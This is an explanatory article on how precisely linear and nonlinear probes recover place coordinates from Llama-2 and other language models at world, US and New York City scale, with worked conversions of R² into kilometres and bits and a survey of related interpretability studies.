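# How precisely language models represent location, from the world map to New York City

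## What does it mean to read a location out of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Although the model is not given a map during training, a simple formula, called a probe, can often estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the numbers the model computes when it processes the place's name. In the best-known geographic use of probes, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of place names through Llama-2, a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They fitted probes for places across the world, in the United States and in New York City.

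### From a name to a hidden state

Language models work on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. Llama-2's list has about 32,000. A common word is usually a single token, but rarer names are split in ways that have little to do with meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tokenizer of Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in the family, splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". "Hawaii" becomes two tokens with a capital letter and four without.

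The model first converts each of the three tokens in "Calgary" into a list of 4,096 numbers, called its embedding. A token's embedding is always the same, so "ary" starts with the same list in "Calgary" as in any other word that contains that token. The lists then pass through 32 layers in turn, each of which revises them. Every layer has an attention step, which mixes information from earlier tokens into a token's list, and a step that transforms each list separately. A token's list after a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation, at that layer. Counting the embeddings as layer 0, "Calgary" produces 99 hidden states, 33 for each token.

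For probing, the last token matters most. Attention in Llama-2 only runs backwards, so the hidden states of "Cal" are identical whether "gary" follows or something else does. The whole name is available only at "ary". Feucht and colleagues give the example of the Space Needle in Seattle: "Space" might begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station", and nothing about Seattle can gather until "Needle" has arrived. (The rule is loose. "The Eiff" probably suffices for the tower in Paris.)

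Several experiments show the model combining a name's tokens at that position. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to recover nearby tokens from a hidden state. The probes became much worse at recovering the current and preceding tokens within the first few layers, but only at the end of a multi-token word or name. The team interprets this as a sign that the model replaces the fragments with a representation of the whole. *Patchscopes* (2024) translates hidden states into text and finds that deeper layers integrate more of a name's tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) matches the hidden state of a name against the model's vocabulary. For "Sukarno", Indonesia's first president, the top matches in the older model GPT-2 include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which are in the right part of the world but the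 wrong country.

Gurnee and Tegmark therefore saved the hidden state of each name's last token at every layer. Putting a question about latitude and longitude before the name made little or no difference to their results, but putting ten random tokens there made them worse.

### The probe and its penalty

A linear probe estimates latitude as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and longitude as a second weighted sum with its own weights. Stack the hidden states of *n* places into a table *A* with one row per place and *d* columns, and their true coordinates into a table *Y* with two columns. The predictions are then *AW*, where *W* holds the weights. Ridge regression, the version that Gurnee and Tegmark used, chooses

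$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W}\; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}Y$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The first term adds up the squared misses over all the places in the training set. The second adds up the squared weights and multiplies them by a number λ, the penalty. In practice one usually adds a constant as well, as Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, does in a rerun of the world experiment, so that the estimate starts from the average location and the weights only have to account for departures from it.

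The penalty is needed because the probe has many weights, 4,096 per coordinate for Llama-2-7B and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter model, while the New York dataset contains fewer than 20,000 places. Without it, the weights can fit chance patterns in the training places that don't hold elsewhere. Raising λ shrinks the weights. If λ is too high, they shrink to almost nothing and the probe predicts roughly the average location for every place. Both studies chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training place from a probe fitted to all the others and keeps the λ with the smallest error. Barenholtz tried 29 values between 0.01 and 100,000.

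The score comes from held-out places, which are not used to fit the weights or choose λ. Within a city, choosing which places to hold out takes some care. Gurnee and Tegmark kept all the sites of one complex, such as LaGuardia airport, on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a probe fitted on one terminal could easily predict the locations of the others.

The probe is restricted to weighted sums because a more flexible probe can learn the task by itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews experiments by Hewitt and Liang that gave words random labels, which a probe can only memorise. Nonlinear probes did nearly as well on the random labels as on real ones, and linear probes usually did much worse, so a linear probe's success on real labels is better evidence about the model than a nonlinear probe's. However, a linear probe can miss information that is stored nonlinearly.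 Gurnee and Tegmark checked this with a small neural network as the probe and gained almost nothing; for New York it did slightly worse. In two smaller models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) found in *More than Correlation* that nonlinear probes were clearly better. Chen, Gan and colleagues also averaged the hidden states over all tokens and measured error differently, so it is hard to say which of these differences matters.

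### Two ways to score the predictions

The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions explain. For one coordinate, with true values *y*, predictions *ŷ* and average *ȳ*,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that goes negative.

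Gurnee and Tegmark also report proximity error. For a given place, it is the share of places whose predictions fall closer to the place's true position than its own prediction does. Random predictions give 0.5 on average and lower is better. Five invented towns along a straight road show both scores at work:

| Town | True position (km) | Predicted position (km) | Miss (km) | Other towns predicted closer to the true position |
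|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 of 4 |
| B | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 of 4 |
| C | 200 | 250 | 50 | 1 of 4 (D) |
| D | 300 | 210 | 90 | 2 of 4 (C and E) |
| E | 400 | 330 | 70 | 0 of 4 |

The proximity errors are 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.15. For R², the squared misses add up to 19,200 and the squared distances from the average position add up to 100,000, so R² is about 0.81. The two scores penalize different errors. The prediction for town E is off by 70 km, which lowers R², but no other town's prediction is closer to E, so its proximity error is zero. Gurnee and Tegmark wanted a measure that judges each miss relative to the other predictions because a 500 km miss matters far more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

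If the towns were 10 km apart and the misses stayed the same, the squared distances from the average would fall to 1,000 and R² would drop to about −18. (A probe fitted to these towns would instead guess near the middle of the road every time, and its R² would be close to 0.) Absolute resolution, the typical error in kilometres, would still be 56 km on average. Relative resolution, the typical error as a fraction of the spread of the places, would go from about 0.4 of the towns' standard deviation to about 4.

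R² follows relative resolution, so it doesn't change if the road and the prediction errors shrink by the same factor. Chen and colleagues point out a quirk of R² at world scale, where squared error on longitude treats 180° east and 180° west as 360° apart, even though they are the same line. This makes no difference within a single city.

Measuring R² at each layer shows how location information builds up through the model. In Barenholtz's rerun with Llama-2-7B, world places score 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude at layer 0, and 0.88 for both at layer 24. The layer-0 scores come from the embedding of the last fragment of each name, such as "ary", before any attention, so that fragment alone predicts roughly half of the variation. Averaging the embeddings of all the fragments raises the scores only a little, to 0.53 and 0.60, so most of the later rise comes from processing inside the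 layers. Gurnee and Tegmark found that scores rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that location is most precise in the later layers of models tuned specifically to locate places from descriptions.

A score near 0.5 is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw probe score can't be interpreted without knowing how well simpler inputs predict the same thing.

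### Readable is not the same as used

A high R² on held-out places shows that the hidden state contains information about location that a weighted sum can extract, but not what that information consists of. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a probe for one property may succeed by detecting another that is merely correlated with it. Barenholtz gives a geographic example from word embeddings computed only from which words occur near each other. The names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and those of western places are closer to words tied to American universities. None of these words contains a longitude, but a weighted sum over enough such cues can approximate one.

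A probe's success also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. The probe is trained separately from the model, so it may pick up a pattern that has no effect on the model's output. Belinkov describes experiments on grammar that gave mixed results. Elazar and colleagues deleted properties such as parts of speech from hidden states and found that deleting a property could do little harm to the model's performance even if the property was easy to probe. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted hidden states to improve the predictions of a probe for singular and plural, and the model's verb agreement improved too.

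Chen and colleagues tried the second approach on location. They gave GPT-Neo a sentence that named a city and left its country to be filled in, and edited the hidden state of the city's last token at layer 12. Edits that moved the probe's estimate towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by 0.0018, a tiny but statistically reliable gain. Edits in the opposite direction reduced accuracy to nearly zero, but pushing a hidden state far enough from its normal values might ruin it whatever it encoded. A more targeted test is harder to explain this way. When they shifted Tokyo's hidden state towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, a separate classifier that reads the country from the model's last layer gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan and China, though the shift was too small to change its top answer.

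Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons in Llama-2-7B whose weights line up with the probe's directions. They set two of these "space neurons" to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten passages where each change most worsened the model's predictions. For one neuron, the affected predictions were mostly codes for the climate of a place. For the other, half were the word "Europe", in sentences about topics such as the tallest volcanoes in Europe. Because the lists include only the worst cases, they don't show how large the effect is on average.

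Together, these experiments make it fairly likely that models use some of the location information that probes find, at the scale of countries, continents and climate zones. They do not test whether models use more precise location information.

### The puzzle

For Llama-2-70B, the same procedure gives an R² of about 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. New York's small size cannot explain the drop by itself, because R² has no units and would still be about 0.91 if the errors shrank in proportion to the map. The errors for New York are larger relative to the size of the map, though in kilometres they may well be far smaller than at world scale.

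A low score is also harder to interpret than a high one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to extract it. The nonlinear probe did no better on New York, which is some evidence that the probe's simplicity is not the problem. Even the score of 0.36 may overstate what the model has learned about the city, since Garg finds that the letters of the names alone predict New York coordinates about as well.

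## How well do location probes do for the world, the United States and New York City?

Earlier attempts to recover locations from word statistics or small language models mostly used a few hundred well-known cities. Gurnee and Tegmark built three much longer lists. These lists differ from one another in more than the area they cover, which makes the low New York score harder to interpret.

### Three lists of places

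| Dataset | Places | Source | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | DBpedia, English Wikipedia | Los Angeles, St. Peter's Basilica, Caspian Sea, Canary Islands |
| United States | 29,997 | DBpedia, census data | Fenway Park, Columbia University, Riverside County |
| New York City | 19,838 | City government's list of points of interest | Borden Avenue Bridge, Trump International Hotel |

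The world list comes from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark collected populated places, natural features and structures, matched each one to its English Wikipedia article, and dropped those whose articles had fewer than 5,000 views from 2018 through 2020, or about five a day. They used page views as a rough guide to whether a language model should know of a place.

They point out some biases in this list. English Wikipedia favors English-speaking countries, and the United Kingdom has far more railway stations in the data than any other country. About a quarter of the names also ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Because the probe reads the hidden state of the last token, it would have been reading the name of the state. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore rewrote these names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County". (This only partly removes the hint,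 since attention can still carry "Iowa" forward to the last token.)

The US list starts with the American structures and natural features in the world list, then adds colleges from DBpedia and counties, cities and zip codes from a site that compiles census data. Many American places share a name (there are 31 Washington Counties), so Gurnee and Tegmark removed duplicate county and city names unless one place had at least twice the population of the next largest. They also dropped cities with fewer than 500 people, most zip codes with fewer than 10,000, and everything outside the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C.

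For New York they used the city government's list of points of interest, which includes schools, places of worship, stations, bridges, government buildings and public housing. They removed many entries for buoys in the waterways. They don't mention requiring a minimum number of page views for the rest or removing duplicate names. The New York list can therefore include a small church that almost nobody has written about, while the world list would have excluded an equally little-known village.

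The test sets also differ. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) reuses the world list and, like the original, holds out 20% of the places for testing. Gurnee and Tegmark group New York complexes but don't describe any similar grouping for the other two lists, so a county can be in the training set while its largest city is in the test set. This makes the New York test somewhat stricter, though it's unclear by how much.

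### The scores

Gurnee and Tegmark ran all three lists through the base versions of Llama-2, which lack the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. The scores below are R² on held-out places. Each probe was applied to the layer 60% of the way through the model (layer 19 of 32 in the smallest). The nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

| Model | Probe | World | United States | New York City |
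|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Linear | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13B | Linear | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | Linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 |

The linear probe's score falls by 0.05 to 0.08 from the world to the United States, depending on the model, and by much more, 0.50 to 0.59, from the United States to New York City.

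But the steps in size are also uneven. The Earth's circumference is about nine times the width of the contiguous United States, which is roughly ninety times as wide as New York City. No list covers a single state or metropolitan region in between, so these results can't show whether probe performance declines steadily or collapses suddenly somewhere below the scale of a country.

New York also scores lowest of all the datasets in the study, including those about dates. Gurnee and Tegmark used the same procedure to predict the death years of historical figures, the release years of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines. The lowest of those scores was 0.564, for headlines in the 7B model.

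The three lists rank in the same order by proximity error as by R², so New York's low score is not a quirk of R² either. For the 70B model, proximity error averages 0.07 across countries, 0.12 across US states and 0.26 across New York's boroughs. By this measure, the New York predictions are still clearly better than chance.

Gurnee and Tegmark don't give margins of error. Garg estimates one for a predictor that uses only the letters of each name, by repeatedly resampling the New York test set one complex at a time. The 95% interval extends about 0.04 either side of that predictor's score. If the probes' scores are similarly uncertain, the difference between 0.219 and 0.237 could easily be noise, but the 70B model's lead is probably real. Because of that lead, Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

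### Why the nonlinear probe matters

A linear probe could score low even if a model's hidden states store locations precisely, because they may store them in a curved form. Suppose a model stored latitude as an angle on a circle. The probe's weighted sum only measures how far a point lies along one straight direction, so it would give the same value to two points on opposite sides of the circle, even though they represent different latitudes.

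Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probe can handle many codes of this kind. For a hidden state *x*, it computes

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first step produces 256 weighted sums, called neurons, and the second combines them into a latitude and a longitude. As each neuron is active for only some hidden states, the probe can in effect apply one rule to places in the Bronx and another to places on Staten Island.

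A nonlinear probe scores slightly higher than a linear probe for the world, by 0.015 to 0.020. For the United States, the change ranges from almost nothing to 0.020. In New York City, the nonlinear probe does worse for all three models, scoring 0.312 on the 70B model against the linear probe's 0.359.

The more flexible nonlinear probe probably does worse because it overfits. It could match the linear probe, since ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*) = *z* means that two neurons per coordinate can reproduce any weighted sum. But for the 70B model it has about 2.1 million parameters, while the linear probe has 16,384 weights, which the ridge penalty keeps small. If New York has the same 80/20 split as the world list, both probes trained on only about 16,000 places. The 7B model's score on the headlines dataset drops similarly, from 0.564 with the linear probe to 0.467 with the nonlinear one.

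So a simple curve in how the model stores locations is unlikely to explain the New York score. A more complicated encoding is harder to rule out, because a network that overfits on 16,000 places could miss it. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) takes another approach to curved encodings. Its probe still reads the hidden states linearly, but it fits smooth functions of location that can be predicted this way, rather than latitude and longitude. The paper applies this method to Gurnee and Tegmark's US list (17,381 places, in Llama-2-7B) and to their release-date data, but not to the New York list.

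Even the linear probe has enough weights to memorize a good deal. Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by reducing each hidden state to its *k* largest principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and refitting the probe with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights. As *k* increased, the predictions were soon in roughly the right order from north to south and from east to west, but R² rose more slowly. Gurnee and Tegmark think this is because location is among the model's more prominent features, and the additional components mainly help the probe convert the model's own coordinates into degrees. Barenholtz found that the world result doesn't depend on thousands of weights. In Llama-2-7B, 300 components gave scores of 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both using all 4,096 dimensions.

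### How the scores change from layer to layer

The table covers one layer per model, but Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a separate probe at every layer. Probe performance rises through the first half of the layers and then plateaus, a pattern that is fairly consistent across the datasets.

They connect this to research on how models recall facts, which found that the early and middle layers retrieve information about a named subject, mostly at the last token of its name. This happens in the step that transforms each token's list of numbers separately. A place's location would then be another fact that these layers retrieve.

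Probing every dataset at 60% depth, rather than at its best layer, probably lowered the scores very little. In Llama-2-7B, 60% depth is layer 19, where Gurnee and Tegmark's world score is 0.881. Barenholtz instead chose layer 24 by testing on part of the training data, and got almost the same score. The choice of layer doesn't explain New York City's low score, since it was still the worst dataset when Gurnee and Tegmark compared results across all layers.

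### Obscurity as an explanation

Gurnee and Tegmark write that they expected the New York result because most of the places in that list are obscure compared with the entries in the other datasets. This is plausible because only the New York list lacks a filter for popularity or size. A model will have seen far more text about the Caspian Sea than about the Borden Avenue Bridge.

But they did not test the explanation. They have no measure of how well known each New York site is, and they don't report whether the probe does better on the Trump International Hotel than on a neighborhood school. Obscurity is also only one of several things that change between the lists:

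- The area is far smaller, so the model has to separate places that are much closer together.
- New York sites can share a name with places elsewhere, such as "City Hall". (Telling the model that the place was in New York made little or no difference.)
- The world list consists mostly of populated places, whereas the New York list consists of individual sites.
- The probe has about half as many training places as it does for the world, which hurts most when the signal is weak.

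The effect of sample size would be easy to check by refitting the world probe on a random 16,000 places. I expect the world score would fall only slightly, given how well Barenholtz's 300 components do, but that would not show how much a smaller sample lowers the score when the signal is weaker. Testing the effect of obscurity requires comparing famous and little-known sites within the same city, or comparing little-known places across a city with equally little-known places across a country.

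### How well the results have held up

These results date from 2023, and the models tested are now several generations old. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded in the preprint that language models learn "literal world models". In the abstract of the 2024 version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, they softened this to "basic ingredients of a world model" and added that further investigation was needed.

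Most later work with these datasets covers only the larger scales. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* fits probes to models of many sizes, but only for the world. It puts each name into the question "Where is X in the world?" and reads the hidden state at the last token of the name, so "Where is" is the only text besides the name that can affect it. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) also uses the world list, to test whether embeddings reflect that longitude loops around the Earth. Barenholtz's rerun matched the published world score for Llama-2-7B to within about 0.01 and gave 0.74 for Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model from another family. He did not include the United States or New York.

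The only rerun of the New York probe seems to be Garg's, from October 2026, which got 0.218 for Llama-2-7B, against the original 0.219. Garg also confirmed that the released split keeps each New York complex together, and matched the strings given to the model token for token across all 186,669 entries in the six datasets. The 7B figure is therefore reliable. For the 70B model, Garg used the published score, so the 0.36 figure still comes only from Gurnee and Tegmark's measurement.

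No one appears to have published a repeat of the New York probe on any model from 2025 or 2026, even though the data and code are public. The closest study is *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, which probes three recent open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, on locations within Los Angeles and London. Before any tuning on these cities, the models' hidden states showed little spatial order. Clusters of the hidden states for Los Angeles were scattered almost at random when plotted on a map. Tuning the models on pairs of locations and descriptions from Airbnb listings made coordinates easier to recover.

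This experiment doesn't show whether recent models would score above 0.36 on New York, because it used Airbnb locations and descriptions rather than site names, and its probe was nonlinear. A model could do badly on it and still represent the location of the Borden Avenue Bridge fairly accurately.

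## What do the scores mean in kilometres, and how else can precision be measured?

Turning an R² score into kilometres takes one more number, the spread of the places in the test.

### From R² to a typical error

In the formula for R², divide both sums by the number of places. The sum of squared errors becomes the average squared error, whose square root *e* is a typical error. The other sum becomes σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the true positions, the usual measure of spread. This gives

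$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{e^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \sigma\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

The five invented towns had a standard deviation of 141 km and an R² of about 0.81, so *e* is 62 km. That is slightly more than their average miss of 56 km, because squaring gives extra weight to large misses.

The factor √(1 − R²) is the share of the spread that remains as error. For Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes, the shares are:

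| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| United States | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| New York City | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Guessing the average location every time would give 1. (Gurnee and Tegmark don't report these shares, which follow from their R² scores by arithmetic. They give a single R² for latitude and longitude together, so the conversion treats the two as equally accurate.)

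The drop in precision from the world to the United States looks larger when measured by relative error. For the 70B model, R² falls only from 0.91 to 0.86, but the relative error grows by about a quarter. The relative error then more than doubles from the United States to New York.

R² makes small differences near 1 look less important than they are. An R² of 0.75 means half the error of a blind guess, and an R² of 0.99 means a tenth of it. The New York score of 0.36 means an error only a fifth smaller than that of a blind guess.

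### A city probe and a globe probe

Gurnee and Tegmark don't give the spread of the New York sites. Suppose it is 8 km both north to south and east to west, which is plausible for a city about 50 km across. Someone who knows only that a site is in New York would do best to guess the average location, and would typically be off by 8 km on each axis. The probe for Llama-2-7B reduces this error to 7.1 km, and the one for Llama-2-70B to 6.4 km. If the spread is 10 km instead, the 70B probe's error is 8 km, which is still 80% of the spread.

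These are errors along a single axis. If they follow a bell curve, the average straight-line miss is about 1.25 times as large, or 10 km for the blind guess and 8 km for the 70B probe. Eight kilometres is about twice the length of Central Park. A detailed map of the city, with a typical error of 1 km on each axis, would need an R² of about 0.984, well above even the world score.

At world scale, the formula gives errors in degrees, which don't convert neatly to kilometres because a degree of longitude is about 111 km at the equator and half that at 60° north. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, avoided this problem by training a linear probe to predict each place's position as a point on a three-dimensional globe. The post uses Gurnee and Tegmark's world list with a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and reads the hidden states 70% of the way through the model. On held-out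 places, the predictions were off by an average of 535 miles, or about 860 km.

The 860 km is a straight-line distance through the Earth, but at this range the route over the surface is less than 1 km longer. It includes vertical error, because the probe can place a city above or below the ground. The error across all 40,000 places would probably be a little larger, because jacob_drori first dropped the roughly 7,000 whose country the model got wrong.

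The average miss is roughly a hundred times larger for the world than for New York, yet the world probe is more informative. A miss of 860 km, about the distance from Paris to Berlin, usually leaves a place in the right part of the world, while a miss of 8 km in New York can easily put a Manhattan church in Queens. Most of the city probe's apparent precision comes from testing only places in New York. Knowing that a site is in the city is enough to reduce the error from 860 km to 10 km, which is more than six halvings. The 70B probe then reduces it to about 8 km, or about a third of another halving.

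### The scores as information

Information theory counts these halvings as bits. Suppose that both the true positions and the probe's errors follow bell curves. Before the prediction, the uncertainty about a coordinate has width σ. Afterwards it has width σ√(1 − R²). The number of bits gained is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

$$B = \log_2\frac{\sigma}{\sigma\sqrt{1-R^2}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-R^2}$$

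For Llama-2-70B, this comes to about 1.7 bits per coordinate for the world, 1.4 for the United States and 0.3 for New York. These figures are also calculated from the published scores rather than published themselves.

Counting both coordinates doubles these figures. The world probe then provides about 3.5 bits, enough to pick out one of 11 equally likely regions, and the US probe provides 2.9 bits, enough for one of seven. The New York probe provides about 0.6 bits, less than the answer to a yes-or-no question would provide, such as whether a site is in the northern half of the list.

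The bell curves are a rough approximation, since places cluster on continents separated by oceans. A bigger problem is that very different situations can produce the same R². A probe could score 0.36 on New York by having a rough idea of where every site is. It could also place 36% of the sites exactly and guess the average location for the rest, provided the two groups are equally spread out. The model would then have a precise map of those sites, perhaps the famous ones, and the estimate of 0.6 bits would be far too low. Plotting the error for each site could distinguish these cases, which the average scores can't do.

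Dividing by the spread also doesn't correct for how well a simpler input would score. In an example Garg gives from biology, probes of scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. But the amount of genetic material sequenced from each cell alone scored 0.60 on the first dataset and only 0.13 on the second. The probes recovered 57% and 52% of the improvement the full input could add to those baseline scores, so by this measure the two results were much closer than their raw scores.

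### What other measures hide

| Measure | What it reports | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Whether places come out in the right order along each axis | All distances |
| Proximity error | The share of other predictions that fall closer to the true point | The size of the miss |
| Distance error | The miss in kilometres | How spread out the places are, and whether the misses share a direction |
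| Hit rate by area | How often the true point falls in the likeliest 1% or 5% of the area | How far away the other points are |
| Accuracy by administrative level | How often the country, state or city is right | Near misses across a border, and all errors inside it |
| Spatial autocorrelation | Whether nearby places have similar hidden states | Where any particular place is |

Gurnee and Tegmark use Spearman's **rank correlation**, which compares the order of the predictions with the true order. In the five-town example, only C and D are in the wrong order, and the correlation is 0.9. It would still be 0.9 if the probe placed all five towns within 5 km of each other in the same order.

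This mattered in their data on release dates. When they left a whole type of work, such as books, out of the training data and then predicted its dates, the 70B model's proximity error rose from 0.16 to 0.27, but the rank correlation stayed high. They think the predictions stayed in roughly the right order but shifted as a group.

The 70B model's proximity error on the world list is 0.07. If the comparison covers the roughly 7,900 held-out places, this means that about 560 other predictions fall closer to a typical place than the prediction for that place does. Proximity error can also stay the same when predictions improve. Averaged across countries, it is 0.071 for both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, although R² rises from 0.881 to 0.911. The averaging may be partly responsible, because it gives a country with a dozen places as much weight as the United States. Taken literally, the definition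 gives a perfect score to a probe that predicts the same point for every place, since no other prediction is then closer.

**Distance error.** An error in kilometres is hard to judge without a baseline. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed several small models for the locations of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. Their best linear probe, for BERT-large, missed by 3,077 km on average. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities and retrained the probe, the error rose to 6,911 km. The error with the real coordinates was 56% lower than with the shuffled ones. For GPT-2, it was 36% lower.

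In the same terms, the 70B probe's R² of 0.36 for New York is a reduction in error of about 20%. Relative to how spread out the places are, Llama-2-70B therefore seems to locate sites in New York less precisely than GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, locates cities around the world. The comparison is loose because Liétard and colleagues averaged distances rather than squared errors and used a different baseline.

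Their baseline, a probe's error with shuffled coordinates, is also flawed because it varies from probe to probe. For the smaller BERT model, a nonlinear probe missed by 4,195 km and a linear one by 3,780 km, yet the nonlinear probe had the higher error reduction (48% against 45%) because its error with shuffled coordinates was larger (8,057 km against 6,920 km). A fixed baseline, such as always guessing the average location, would avoid this.

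A single distance can also combine two kinds of error. Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025), in *The World As Large Language Models See It*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck, Austria. The typical errors were similar, at 268 m and 317 m. But GPT-4o's answers were scattered, with a standard deviation of 153 m from north to south around a point 214 m too far north. Gemini's varied by less than 20 m around a point 316 m too far north. Subtracting that offset would fix almost all of Gemini's error and less than half of GPT-4o's. Abbasi and colleagues suspect that better-known landmarks to the north, such as the Golden Roof, pull the estimates towards them. As the test covers one monument, it says little about how well either model knows the rest of Innsbruck. (R² would be no help here, because a single place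 has no spread.)

**Hit rate by area.** *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* uses this measure for a separate model that turns a written description into a probability map of Los Angeles or London. The score is the share of true locations that fall within the highest-rated 1% or 5% of the city's area. It suits vague descriptions, such as "a short walk from the beach", because the highest-rated area can be several separate patches. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe has to give one point, so if a name could equally refer to a church in the Bronx or one in Brooklyn, the point with the lowest expected squared error is halfway between them.

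Hit rate is a relative measure, like R², because 1% of a large city is a bigger target than 1% of a small one. One percent of New York's land area is about 8 km², the size of a circle with a radius of 1.6 km. Under the assumptions used above, a circle of that size around the 70B probe's prediction would contain the true site about 3% of the time, compared with about 2% for a circle around the average location.

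**Accuracy by administrative level** is the natural measure when a model answers with a place name rather than coordinates, but it depends on where the borders run. *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle GPS coordinates, uses a single reference point for each city and gives no credit for naming a neighbouring city, even if the coordinates lie close to the boundary.

### Do nearby places have similar hidden states?

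Spatial autocorrelation doesn't require a probe. It is high when nearby places have similar values of some quantity, as with temperature or house prices, and near zero when values are scattered over the map at random. The standard measure is Moran's *I*. For places with values *x*, average *x̄* and weights *w* that are positive for neighbouring pairs,

$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

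A pair of neighbours adds to the total when both values are above average or both are below it, and subtracts from the total when one is above and the other is below.

In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) applied this to each number in the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct separately. They used 6,294 populated places in the United Kingdom, 9,959 in Italy and 4,090 in the four states around New York City (New York, New Jersey, Connecticut and Pennsylvania). For each place, they recorded 4,096 numbers just after the attention step in each of three layers (early, middle and late). Of these 12,288 numbers, which they call neurons, 1,841 (15%) had a statistically significant Moran's *I* of at least 0.3.

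Some of this similarity comes from the prompts. De Sabbata and colleagues added the state, Italian province or UK country after each name to distinguish places with the same name, then averaged the activations over all the tokens. The word "Pennsylvania" therefore contributes to the average for every place in Pennsylvania, which makes the averages for neighbouring places more similar, whatever information the model encodes about them.

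They expected some of this effect and looked for patterns that don't follow the regions in the prompts. One neuron's activation rises steadily from northern to southern Italy, although no prompt mentions north or south. This is better evidence, but it could still reflect where the model locates Italy's hundred or so provinces rather than the towns inside them. Another neuron's activation is high in East Anglia and the East Midlands and low in large cities such as London and Manchester, a pattern that neither region names nor a simple gradient would produce.

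Many neurons each responded to unrelated areas, such as New York State and Northern Ireland. This fits the idea of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. To separate the features, De Sabbata and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each set of activations as a combination of features from a much larger list. One of the resulting features responds to southern Italy as a whole, and another responds to large cities such as New York, London and Milan.

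Only 67 of the 32,768 features, or 0.2%, passed the same test for autocorrelation. But 99.53% of the features were zero for every place name, and the 67 are over 40% of the roughly 154 that were ever active. The low percentage therefore mostly reflects an autoencoder that was far too large for the data, though De Sabbata and colleagues read it as a sign that the model stores geographic information sparsely and diffusely.

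De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues call the evidence from probes and sparse autoencoders only preliminary and try a more direct test in a follow-up, *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026). They gave the model Gemma 2 2B sentences that placed a British town some distance "from the city of", with distances from five to a thousand miles. They then replaced some of the activations with those from a sentence that said "near the city of" and measured how far the model's next-word predictions moved towards its predictions for the "near" sentence. The change was generally larger for distances in the hundreds of miles, which suggests that the model treats short distances as closer in meaning to "near". However, the two sentences have different numbers of tokens, so their activations don't line up exactly.

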